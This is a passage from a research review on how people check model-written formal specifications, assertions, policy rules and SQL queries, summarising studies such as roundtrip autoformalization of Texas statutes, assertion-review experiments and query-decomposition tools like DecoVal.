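Statutes have no official formal version to compare with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) studied 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. A model formalises each rule, describes the resulting formula in English, then writes a second formula from that description. Each step is a separate call with no memory of the others. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

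If they aren't, a model judge identifies the first step that went wrong. The model redoes that step and any later ones, up to three times.

| Model | Traffic, first attempt | Traffic, after repair | Wildlife, first attempt | Wildlife, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with Claude locating the errors | 61.3% | 90.7% | 67.1% | 94.7% |

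These figures are the shares of rules whose two formulas agreed, so they don't directly measure how many formulas match the law. When Claude did all the work, it blamed the last step in 55% to 60% of its diagnoses. Redoing that step changes neither the first formula nor its English description, so much of the improvement came from fixing the test. Claude blamed the English description in 21% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 8% for wildlife rules. These diagnoses are uncertain, since a human annotator agreed with only 7 of 11.

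The annotator, one of the researchers, also compared 25 of Claude's first formulas with the law without knowing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 formulas that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other formulas each had only a minor fault. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that formulas that fail are often faithful.

A description can also pass when it is wrong, as in the round trip that Clark and Katz tested, because a condition missing from the first formula will probably be missing from the description and the second formula too. A person could still notice the omission by comparing the description with the statute, so the solver can't replace that comparison. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to make the comparison, and it classified about 16% of the descriptions that had passed as unrelated to the statute or in conflict with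 it. Some of these may be false alarms, because the model was not built for legal text.

None of the repair methods worked on 26 of the rules. The researchers found four patterns among them:

- The fixed vocabulary for the formulas had no term for something in the rule, so the two formulas used different substitutes.
- The rule combined several conditions with "and" and "or", and the two formulas grouped them differently.
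- The rule suspended a duty in certain cases, and its meaning was reversed along the way. For example, "drivers need not keep right on one-way roads" could become "drivers on one-way roads do not keep right", and then a ban on keeping right.
- A number depended on something else, such as a limit that varies by type of vehicle, and the dependency disappeared.

Reviewers of English summaries should probably look especially for the last three patterns. The study treated each rule separately, but an exception in one section of a law can change the meaning of a rule in another.

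### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already asks people to approve formal rules with the help of English accounts. Its Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. The company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into formal rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example about parental leave:

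```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

AWS's service can store a readable English version with each rule, according to *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionRule*. For example, the English version of a rule could be "A full-time employee who has worked for the employer for more than 12 months is eligible."

The service also produces a "fidelity report" for subject experts who don't know formal logic. The report breaks the document into short numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. It scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, and gives a written reason for each rule's accuracy score. These scores lack the certainty of the service's later logical checks because a solver can't compare a handbook with a formula.

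Small differences in wording could easily survive this review. Suppose the handbook offers leave "after a year" and the formula is paraphrased as "more than 12 months". A reader might think the two mean the same thing, but the formula excludes someone who has worked exactly 12 months. A concrete case would show the difference. AWS can generate scenarios from the rules for people to judge, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes test questions and answers drawn from the document.

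For documents with complicated prose, AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests having a model rewrite the text as clear rules before uploading it, and tells users to review the result against the original. That review is essential because the fidelity report for an uploaded rewrite compares the formal rules with the rewrite, and a condition lost in rewriting will be missing from both.

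*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports over 99% "soundness" for the service, meaning it very rarely accepts an invalid statement as valid. The figure covers statements checked against an existing policy, so it doesn't measure how well the policy matches the handbook. There seem to be no published figures on how often the readable versions misstate their rules, or how often experts approve a wrong rule after reading the fidelity report.

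### Firewalls and other configurations

It is hard to find published measurements of how accurately models explain firewall rules or network configurations. The same may be true of infrastructure plans, which list the changes a tool will make to a company's servers and networks. Research on firewalls has studied the reverse task, turning plain-language requests into rules. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) tests whether a system turns requests such as "Allow WebServer to reach DB" into the expected rules, and counts only a 100% match as a pass.

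Exact analysis could provide a standard for such descriptions, as it does for access policies, but only if the software can interpret the configuration. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) reports that none of the publicly available tools could handle the real firewall rules its author tried to analyse. One tool gave the right answer for a storage device's firewall only after the first two rules were removed. These tools may have improved since, but anyone who uses one to check a model's summary should first confirm that it can interpret every rule.

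## Experiments with people reviewing specifications and assertions

The experiments in this section showed people a formal statement and recorded whether they accepted it. Most of the studies discussed so far checked a text without asking anyone to make a decision. The audits at the end of the section count the errors in specifications that had already passed some form of checking.

### How the assertion experiment worked

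An *assertion* is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a condition is false. An assertion about a function's result is a postcondition that a computer can check while the program runs. Reading one line is quicker than reading a whole function, so some researchers have suggested that people review model-written assertions instead of the code. Kaufman and Murali tested whether programmers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

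Their 86 participants could all read Python, and about two-thirds were professional developers. Each judged ten assertions. The screen showed a short function, a description of what it should do, the assertion and, in most cases, an English comment explaining it. Participants had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

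The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Every assertion appeared in five versions, one with no comment and one each with an exact, under-specified, over-specified and doubly wrong comment. Older OpenAI models wrote the assertions and drafted the comments, which the researchers sorted into the four kinds by hand.

In this experiment, an assertion counts as correct if it never stops the program when the result is right, even if it lets wrong results through.

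### The common-elements function

One function takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed, its correct assertion is:

```
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))
```

The first half requires every element of the result to be in both lists. The second half requires the result to be in order and free of repeats. The incorrect assertion is:

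```
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` contains 1, 1 and 2, and `b` contains 1 and 4. The correct result is a single 1. The part in square brackets goes through `a` and keeps each value that is also in `b` and occurs exactly once in the result. Both 1s in `a` qualify, so it produces 1, 1, which doesn't equal the result, and the assertion stops a correct program. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` counts occurrences in the result, which has no repeats, instead of in `a`, so it doesn't remove repeats as it appears to.

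Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one caught the mistake. This was the widest gap among the 26 functions. Only about 14 people on average judged each assertion, so the 10% may represent a single person.

The 92% who accepted the assertion were right by the rules of the experiment, but the assertion is weak. Both it and the incorrect assertion accept an empty list, as does Lahiri's specification for the same task. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings rose with the share of bugs the assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18, too weak to help much in deciding about a single assertion.

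These are the comments for the correct assertion, slightly reworded:

| Kind of comment | What it says about the result |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted with no repeats |
| Under-specified | Every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Over-specified | As in the exact comment, and each element appears exactly once in each list |
| Doubly wrong | It contains all the elements that the two lists have in common |

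The doubly wrong comment is probably the most dangerous for someone approving the assertion, because it describes what the function is supposed to do. A reader who believed it would think the assertion rules out an empty list.

### Half of the incorrect assertions passed

Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about as many incorrect assertions as they would have caught by guessing at random.

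Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. The researchers also found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. A modest effect could go undetected in a sample of 86, but experience clearly didn't solve the problem.

Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, while those who accepted one spent 97 seconds. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. Taking longer may help people find errors, or people who already suspect an error may spend longer confirming it.

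### What the comments changed

In a plan registered before the analysis, Kaufman and Murali predicted that comments would help. They found that comments, even exact ones, didn't significantly improve people's answers. People spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion with an exact comment than on one with no comment.

Participants were less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones. The odds ratio was 0.58, so, for example, someone who is right 67% of the time with exact comments would be right about 54% of the time with under-specified ones. This finding is tentative because the p-value was 0.037 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper's abstract attributes the harm to "low-quality" comments in general, but the only significant loss it reports is for under-specified ones.

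Under-specified comments also raised people's average confidence, from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with none, but the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only. Each figure is based on roughly 140 judgments, so chance could easily produce a gap that size.

One possible reason for the harm is that the incorrect assertions in this experiment were all too strict. An under-specified comment leaves out a requirement, and if that requirement is the faulty one, the comment hides the fault, much as the over-specified account of the invoice rule hid the auditors. But if this were the whole explanation, the harm should be limited to incorrect assertions, and the researchers found no sign that comments affected correct and incorrect assertions differently.

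### Why the errors were hard to see

The researchers then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, always with an exact comment. They chose the three functions with the largest gap between correct and incorrect assertions in the main experiment, and the two with the smallest.

| What the function does | Caught the incorrect assertion | Recognised the correct assertion |
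|---|---|---|
| Finds the common elements of two lists | 10% | 92% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a given distance | 18% | 77% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined into a balanced one | 82% | 18% |
| Checks whether three numbers are whole and one is the sum of the others | 75% | 82% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 60% | 61% |

In 31 of the 50 responses, participants read the English first and then checked the formal text against it, many of them piece by piece. This works well when a piece is missing. For example, the incorrect assertion for the three-numbers function left out the requirement that all three be whole numbers, and one participant pointed this out.

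The same method probably fails for common elements because the incorrect assertion doesn't seem to be missing anything. The description asks for elements that are sorted, unique and common to both lists, and the assertion contains `sorted`, `== 1` and `x in b`. The mistake is in how these parts are combined, and a reader is unlikely to see it without trying a list with repeats.

Participants tried such examples, but mostly after they had become suspicious. They judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 cases and worked through a failing example in 18 of them. In 14 of those 18, the example confirmed a doubt they already had. They only occasionally looked for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed right.

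Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 responses, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with only 4 of the other 38. This doesn't show that intuition caused the errors, because people may fall back on it when an assertion is too hard to work through.

People lean towards accepting the assertions they are shown, but they don't accept everything. Most participants rejected the *correct* assertion for the brackets function, which in practice would be a false alarm.

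### What the experiment leaves open

The most important limitation for approvals is that participants saw the assertion as well as the comment, so a programmer who doubted a comment could check it against the code. The finance manager can't do this with the invoice rule, so a misleading sentence might do far more damage. An exact sentence might also help more when there is nothing else to read. The experiment's figures therefore don't measure approval from English alone.

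There seems to be no published experiment that measured how often reviewers accept a wrong specification or assertion when they see only a model's paraphrase of it. Ye and Yin's sessions with users did not measure this either. The closest substitute is an experiment in which some of the rules appeared in plain English, although no language model wrote them.

### Rules for a game of capture the flag

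In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had 62 people check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can refer to measured quantities such as a robot's position. Each participant judged 30 cases, each showing everyone's starting position and the rules that the blue team's plan had to obey. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, no plan can obey the rules, or some plan obeys the rules and loses.

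Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so always answering that every plan wins would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average participant. Participants had a reason to try, because they earned 67 cents for each right answer and the best scorer received a bonus.

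The rules appeared in three formats:

- The *formula* was the raw logical notation. Several participants said that the unfamiliar symbols held them back.
- The *text* translated each symbol into English, with each condition on its own line and indents to show which conditions belonged together. Participants tended to prefer this format, though their ratings differed only slightly.
- The *tree* arranged the conditions as a series of yes-or-no branches. Some participants found it the easiest format and others the hardest.

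Siu and colleagues found that the format made no significant difference to accuracy. They report a statistical test but do not give a separate score for each format.

The results for the text format are discouraging for paraphrases. The text was a literal translation, so it omitted nothing and couldn't drift towards what the blue team wanted. People still struggled, presumably because a reader can understand each condition without working out everything the conditions allow. For example, suppose a rule requires a robot to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. A robot that starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there obeys the rule but doesn't win. A reader could easily miss this case, because it is natural to imagine the robot fetching the flag and bringing it back.

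The experiment can't show whether a model's summary would do better than this literal text. A summary might help by explaining such consequences, but it might also get them wrong.

Self-reported familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with score (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Researchers in the field may be overconfident too. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

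### A bias towards accepting

In both experiments, people accepted what they reviewed too readily. In the assertion experiment, about half of the assertions were correct, but participants judged roughly 62% correct. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers who knew temporal logic. These participants did better overall, but some groups again had more trouble when the right answer was "no".

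Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may trust text from a model too much. This can't be the only reason, because Siu and colleagues wrote the rules for their experiment without a language model. Their explanation is that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Checking a rule properly means considering every plan it allows, and a single bad one may be hard to find. The think-aloud results fit this explanation, since participants rarely searched for a counterexample unless something already looked wrong.

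This bias is in the worse direction for approvals. It's unclear how strong it is in the workplace, where most artifacts may be correct. Reviewers who rarely see an error might become even quicker to accept, but they would also have more to lose than experiment participants if they missed one.

### Judging examples instead

Siu and colleagues recommend trying to have people choose among several specifications and showing them examples of what each one permits. Prasad, Austen and colleagues combined the two in a tool called PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026). They expect that people judging complicated formal statements will mostly just click "yes", as many do with security warnings.

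PICK starts with several candidate artifacts for the same request. It computes examples on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK discards any candidate that disagrees with the user twice. If no candidates remain, it reports that none of them fits.

The researchers tested PICK on *regular expressions*, patterns that describe what a piece of text may look like. One task was to find a pattern for valid calendar dates, and all four candidates were wrong. One allowed 31 days in April but only 30 in January. "Accepts dates with the right number of days for each month" would be a natural but false description of it, and a reader who saw only that description would have no reason to object. Almost anyone shown the date 04/31/2024 can see that the pattern shouldn't accept it.

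Each of the three groups had 50 participants. One group chose directly from the list of expressions, and the other two judged examples, one with the list in view and one without it.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, with the list | Judged examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b, with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
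| Calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names for variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Examples helped a great deal with the first task and with dates. For times, only the group that judged examples without seeing the list did significantly better than the group that chose directly. For variable names, neither group that judged examples did significantly better. Seeing the list made no significant difference to people who judged examples.

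The result for dates is especially relevant to approvals because it shows that users can discover that every candidate is wrong by repeatedly rejecting examples the candidates accept. About two-thirds of the participants who judged examples discovered this, compared with about a quarter of those who read the expressions. The other third or so of those who judged examples ended up with a wrong pattern or no clear answer.

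Prasad and colleagues also report a significant improvement for access policies. The finance manager would probably find it easier to say whether a particular auditor should be allowed to open a particular invoice than to judge the whole rule. But the comparison group for regular expressions read the raw expressions with no English explanation, so we don't know whether examples work better than a faithful paraphrase, or how well the two would work together.

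### Errors that survived review and proof

Test sets for software verification contain hundreds or thousands of specifications, which their makers have usually checked in some way before publishing. Audits of these sets show which errors in the specifications get past those checks, but nobody in the audits approved anything based on an English summary.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark behind the figures that Amster and colleagues cited. Models had translated many of its specifications from one formal language to another, and a model judge had compared the translations with the originals. The researchers then inspected five specifications from each combination of language and source, chosen at random from those for which a model had already written a program and proved it correct. Of those they inspected, about 9% were too weak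 and another 15% were poor translations.

Those percentages may not apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample gave small sources as much weight as large ones and included only solved tasks. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks. Still, all of these programs had passed verification, roughly a quarter of them against a specification that didn't mean what it was supposed to.

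Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, compared human review with automated proof as ways to find errors in specifications. Models translated 300 programming problems into Lean and wrote each postcondition in two forms, one stating what counts as a correct answer and one that a computer can run on test cases. All 300 translations had passed the tests and a set of model judges. One of the researchers then compared every part of each translation with the original problem and had to support each recorded error with a test case that exposed it. Separately, an automated system tried to prove that the two forms of each postcondition always agree.

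Together the two methods found 14 errors in the specifications:

| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both | 3 |
| Attempted proof only | 2 |

The nine errors that only the reviewer found had all remained after a successful proof. Each pair of postconditions agreed because both contained the same misunderstanding of the problem.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed is a good example of what careful reading can overlook. The formula has this structure:

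```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

The writer meant that for every position i below n, A is true exactly when B is true, but Lean groups the symbols as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. When i is not below n, the part in brackets is true, so B must be true even for positions that don't exist in the data. The postcondition therefore rejected every possible output. The reviewer knew Lean and still read the formula as its writer had meant it. An English paraphrase could easily repeat the intended meaning too, and then a reader who doesn't know Lean could not find the error.

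Wang and colleagues also had two experts review 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that automatic checks had accepted. The experts confirmed 90. The other 10 all lacked a limit on the input, such as a range of allowed values. Dropping such a limit is less harmful than dropping a condition from an access policy, such as the login check in the invoice rule, which would let more people in. A program that meets a specification without the limit must give right answers for more inputs, including the intended ones.

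The highest error rate comes from CLEVER, a set of 161 problems with specifications that people had written in Lean, drawn from the same collection that Kaufman and Murali used. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) asked three AI agents to write their own specification for each problem and prove it equivalent to the human one. If an agent could not, it had to explain what was wrong. The audit concluded that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably faulty, and CLEVER's makers reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier automatic test of the same set had flagged only 18 problems.

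Of the 80, 21 came from misreading the English description and another 48 from how the writer expressed the idea in Lean. The most common fault in the second group was writing "and" where the specification needed "if". For example, a function might need to return the largest number in a list, as long as the list isn't empty. A faulty specification might say that the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest number. No program can satisfy that when the list is empty, even if the request left that case open. "For a non-empty list, the result is the largest number" sounds like a fair description of both the faulty and the correct specification, so a reviewer would need a more literal paraphrase, or an example with an empty list, to notice the difference.

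Agents that tried to prove programs correct exposed only about half of CLEVER's faulty specifications. For most of the rest, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 did this for 34 faulty specifications.

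## Experiments with people checking database queries

A reviewer can run a database query, unlike a specification, and look at the rows it returns. But a wrong query usually also returns rows, and they often look reasonable.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, had 20 people who knew SQL answer 12 questions each. Half used a tool in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL, and half wrote it themselves. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and other authors called Adams. The query returned 39, which looks plausible, but the right answer was 21.

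Most wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible rows. These queries accounted for 34 of the 65 wrong answers from people with the tool and 26 of the 43 from people who wrote their own SQL.

### A threshold over the wrong orders

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, give an example based on a standard database benchmark. In simplified form, a company wants the revenue from unusually small orders, meaning orders below 20% of the average quantity for the same part. The query needs a threshold for each part:

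```
SELECT 0.2 * AVG(quantity) FROM orders WHERE part = this_part
```

If the model leaves out the condition after `WHERE`, the query takes the average over all parts. Suppose washer orders average 1,000 units and pump orders average 10, with equally many orders of each. The thresholds should be 200 washers and 2 pumps, but the faulty query uses 101 for both. It therefore counts an ordinary order of 10 pumps as unusually small and misses an order of 150 washers, yet still returns a believable revenue figure.

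Here are two paraphrases of the faulty query:

- "Adds up the revenue from orders below 20% of the average quantity."
- "Works out one average quantity across the orders for all parts, then adds up the revenue from orders below 20% of that average."

The first paraphrase is true of the query, but a reader who asked for an average per part will assume it means that average and miss the fault. The second makes the fault visible, at least to a reader who remembers the request.

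### Knowing SQL is limited protection

In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, people using the tool could always see and edit the generated SQL. They answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who wrote their own queries. Chance could explain the gap (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out. People using the tool took about 31% less time per question, so the two groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour.

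Plausible wrong answers made up 28% of all submissions with the tool and 22% without it, so writing the query oneself doesn't seem to prevent them.

Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the 11 sessions with usable recordings, people who wrote their own SQL were right on 65% of the tasks where they said something positive and 67% of the others. For people who used the tool, the figures were 57% and 38%, but these come from only four people. Confusion was a better guide, because people in both groups were right less often on tasks where they sounded confused.

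The experiment gave people no English explanations of the queries, so it shows only how well people check queries using the SQL and the results. Every question also came with a hint naming the relevant columns, which real requests seldom include.

### Explanations from templates

The experiment closest to the finance manager's situation is in *Speak to your Parser* by Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020). Ten annotators who didn't know SQL saw a question, an overview of the database with a few sample rows, and an English explanation of a model's query. They decided whether the query answered the question and, if not, described what to change. The researchers had written templates for explaining common kinds of query, and software filled in the table and column names.

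Annotators accepted 96.4% of the 427 correct queries. They also accepted 279 of the other 4,982 queries, which differed from the reference answer. The researchers examined those 279 and found that 95.5% were equivalent to the reference. Annotators therefore wrongly approved about 13 of some 4,700 faulty queries, or 0.3%.

A company shouldn't expect a rate that low. Only about 13% of the queries were correct, even counting those equivalent to the reference, so the annotators had good reason to expect errors. The model dated from 2019, and some of its mistakes were glaring. When asked for races held between 2009 and 2011, it produced a query for racing circuits with a *latitude* between 2009 and 2011. The researchers also reviewed samples of the work, removed inaccurate annotators and redid their annotations. The remaining annotators spent about six minutes on each query, probably longer than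 a busy manager would. Still, the result suggests that people who can't read SQL can catch obvious errors when the English is faithful to the query.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Most of the later studies scored the final query, after participants had checked it and, if necessary, repaired it. A participant could fail by missing the error, or by noticing it and being unable to fix it. Only the first failure leads to a wrongful approval, because a reviewer who notices the error can refuse to approve the query.

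In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues asked 26 people to repair queries that were all wrong. The participants ranged from beginners to experienced SQL users, and each worked under all four conditions:

| Help available, besides the SQL and its result | Repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanations with results for each step, and menus for changing names (a tool called DIY) | 56% |
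| A diagram of the query | 60% |
| A chatbot that asks about the query (MISP) | 53% |

The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). This is discouraging for efforts to help people repair queries, but it is weaker evidence about approvals. Most participants found the step-by-step explanations useful for finding the wrong part of a query, but half found them useless for repairing it. The menus could only swap one name for another, so they did not help when a query needed a new condition.

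The way the researchers handled the data also makes wrongful approvals hard to see. They discarded the cases, under 10% of the total, in which a participant moved on without changing the query. They treated these as skipped tasks, but a participant who believed the query was right would also have left it unchanged. The discarded cases may therefore include the wrongful approvals.

When participants ignored the tool they were offered, the researchers counted the task under "none". Experienced users ignored the tools about half the time, often because they could already see the error. This probably made the group without help look stronger.

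### Steps that people can edit

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a tool that lets people repair a query by editing its English explanation. The tool explains each part of the query in a numbered step. If a step mentions the wrong month, for example, the user corrects the sentence, and the tool rewrites only that part of the SQL.

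The researchers compared STEPS with DIY and MISP. Their 24 participants, 10 of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes with each tool to complete up to eight tasks. The table gives averages per person, and its wrong-answer column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Tool | Completed | Correct | Wrong | Skipped | Share of completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
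| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 86% |

A task that someone completed but got wrong is close to a wrongful approval, because the person submitted the query as finished. People using STEPS got a far smaller share of their completed tasks wrong than people using MISP. The two groups were much closer in the number of wrong queries they submitted per session, at 1.0 with STEPS and 1.3 with MISP. People using MISP got through fewer than half as many tasks, so they had fewer chances to submit a wrong query.

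*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on STEPS and also highlights the tables and columns that each step mentions and shows the rows that remain after it. The paper reports that 30 participants got 85% of their completed tasks right with SQLucid, compared with 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP.

These figures are within a point of those for STEPS. Sessions averaged 79 minutes in both studies, and each paper quotes a participant, P12, saying nearly the same thing about learning SQL from the tool. The studies may share some data, so it seems safer to count them as one result.

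SQLucid's first query was right in 48% of tasks, and participants ended with a wrong query in 15% of the tasks they completed. If no one changed a correct query into a wrong one, about 30% of the initially wrong queries were never fixed. Presumably some participants missed the error, and others noticed it but described the correction badly. The software was probably not the main obstacle, because STEPS produced the right query about 98% of the time when a program simulated a user who found every error and described every correction clearly.

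A second experiment with eight people tested SQLucid with some of its features removed. With only the written steps, participants got 81.6% of completed tasks right. Adding both the highlighting and the intermediate results raised this only to 84.3%, though participants completed more tasks and felt more confident. The added confidence could be a drawback for someone who has to approve a query, since accuracy hardly improved.

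Intermediate results can still reveal errors that an English explanation does not. One of SQLucid's designers used it for 100 tasks and got 89 right. In one failure, the query looked for French citizens with `Citizenship = French`, but the database stored the country as "France". The explanation "Keep the records where citizenship is French" would seem to match the request perfectly, but the query would find nobody, and an empty table after that step is hard to overlook.

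### Splitting the query into blocks

*DecoVal*, the tool from Zhang and colleagues, splits a query into smaller queries called *blocks* and gives each one its own question. The benchmark query behind the small-orders example, which covers only one brand and type of container, has four blocks:

1. Which parts are of the right brand and container type?
2. What is the threshold for a given part?
3. Which orders are below the threshold for their part?
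4. How much revenue per year do those orders bring in?

The missing condition is easy to notice in the second block because the question is about a given part, but the SQL doesn't use that part.

If a model did the splitting, it might quietly correct the error or add a new one, so DecoVal uses fixed rules:

1. Software turns the query into a tree of operations, such as combining two tables or filtering rows.
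2. It may change the order of some operations, but only in ways that give the same result on every database.
3. It cuts the tree into blocks, and each block reads the output of earlier blocks as if it were a table. If a block needs a value from elsewhere, such as the part whose threshold it works out, that value becomes an explicit input.

Replacing each reference to a block with that block's SQL produces a query equivalent to the original, including any mistakes in it. The researchers prove this for queries whose conditions always give the same answer for the same data and never cause a runtime error. Software also reassembles the finished blocks and checks them against the original query.

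There are many possible ways to split a query. Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but each one is another chance to make a mistake. DecoVal estimates how reliably a person would judge a block with this formula:

reliability = s^γ × exp(−β × total excess)

The excess measures how far a block goes beyond the person's comfortable limit for each feature, such as the number of joins (places where the query combines two tables). If the limit is 2 and the block has 4 joins, the excess is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. With the default β of ln 2, an excess of 1 halves the estimated reliability. The other factor, s, is based on a model's ratings of how natural a unit the block is, which are high for a list of eligible parts and low for half of a condition. The parameter γ sets how much those ratings count.

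DecoVal multiplies the reliabilities of the blocks, applies a small penalty for each block and picks the split with the highest result. Three blocks with a reliability of 0.9 each have a combined reliability of about 0.73, so splitting helps only if the person would judge the whole query less reliably than that. The researchers based the limits on earlier research on common errors and on their own judgment, without fitting them to anyone's results.

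A model then writes the question for each block except the last, whose question is the original request. The model's input includes the request, the block's output columns, and the questions and SQL of the blocks that use that block's output. It excludes the block's own SQL because, if that SQL is wrong, the model might write a question that matches it. claimcheck does the reverse and withholds the requirement from the model that describes the specification. In both designs, a judge compares the model's answer with text that the model wasn't given.

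### What 20 students caught

The researchers invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 took part. Each participant checked one whole query and one that DecoVal had split into blocks, with the SQL visible in both cases.

| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on a faulty query | 486 seconds | 931 seconds |
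| Median time on a correct query | 947 seconds | 708 seconds |

The students judged each query and didn't have to repair it, so each failure to reject a faulty query is a wrongful approval. One faulty query should have listed every university subject tied for the highest enrolment, but it listed only one. Another rounded a department's average enrolment down. With blocks, students identified the faulty block or one that used its output in 9 of the 10 rejections.

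The sample is very small. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 62% to 98% with blocks and from 15% to 65% with the whole query. An exact test on the counts gives p of about 0.02, but it doesn't account for the same students working both ways. The experiment used only four different faulty queries, so other errors might give quite different results. It also included only six judgments of correct queries, too few to rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms.

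Blocks may help partly because they make people look for longer. The students spent about twice as long on faulty queries shown as blocks, although they spent some of that time reading more blocks after finding the error. The researchers tested repeated checking separately, with a model as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 61 of 243 faulty queries when it judged each whole query once, and 83 when it judged the whole query as many times as there were blocks. It rejected 97 when it judged the blocks instead, so more than half of the improvement came from extra attempts. People may behave differently, but a reviewer could try the easier remedy of checking a query twice.

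### When a block's question is wrong

The proof that the blocks recompose to the original query covers only the SQL, not the English questions. The whole query answers the request if every block answers its question and the questions fit together. But if the model misunderstands the request, it might write "What is 20% of the average quantity over all parts?" The faulty threshold block answers that question exactly, so a careful student would accept it.

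The students' task was to judge whether each block's SQL answered its question, not whether the question was right. A reviewer could first compare the questions with the original request without knowing SQL, but the experiment didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues say that finding more reliable ways to assign questions to blocks is an open problem.

Some errors also come from how blocks combine. In one query, a join kept rows that had no match, and a later grouping turned each of them into an extra row of the result. The join and the grouping were in separate blocks with correct questions, and each looked right on its own. The model judge missed the error when checking the blocks separately but caught it in the whole query. It caught 13 errors only in the whole query, including some of this kind, so reviewers who use blocks should still check the whole query.

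The finance manager couldn't do what the students did, because every judgment involved reading some SQL.

### Picking the right answer instead of the right query

Reviewers can judge what queries return instead of reading the SQL, much as PICK's users judged examples of text. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2023) tried this with people who couldn't program. A model proposes several queries for a request, and software searches for a small database on which they give different answers. The person picks the right answer, and the software infers which query is correct.

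For the small-orders request, the software could invent a few orders for washers and pumps. The correct query would count an order of 150 washers, and the faulty one would count an order of 10 pumps. Someone who knows what the company means by "unusually small" could choose between the queries without thinking about how to word the threshold.

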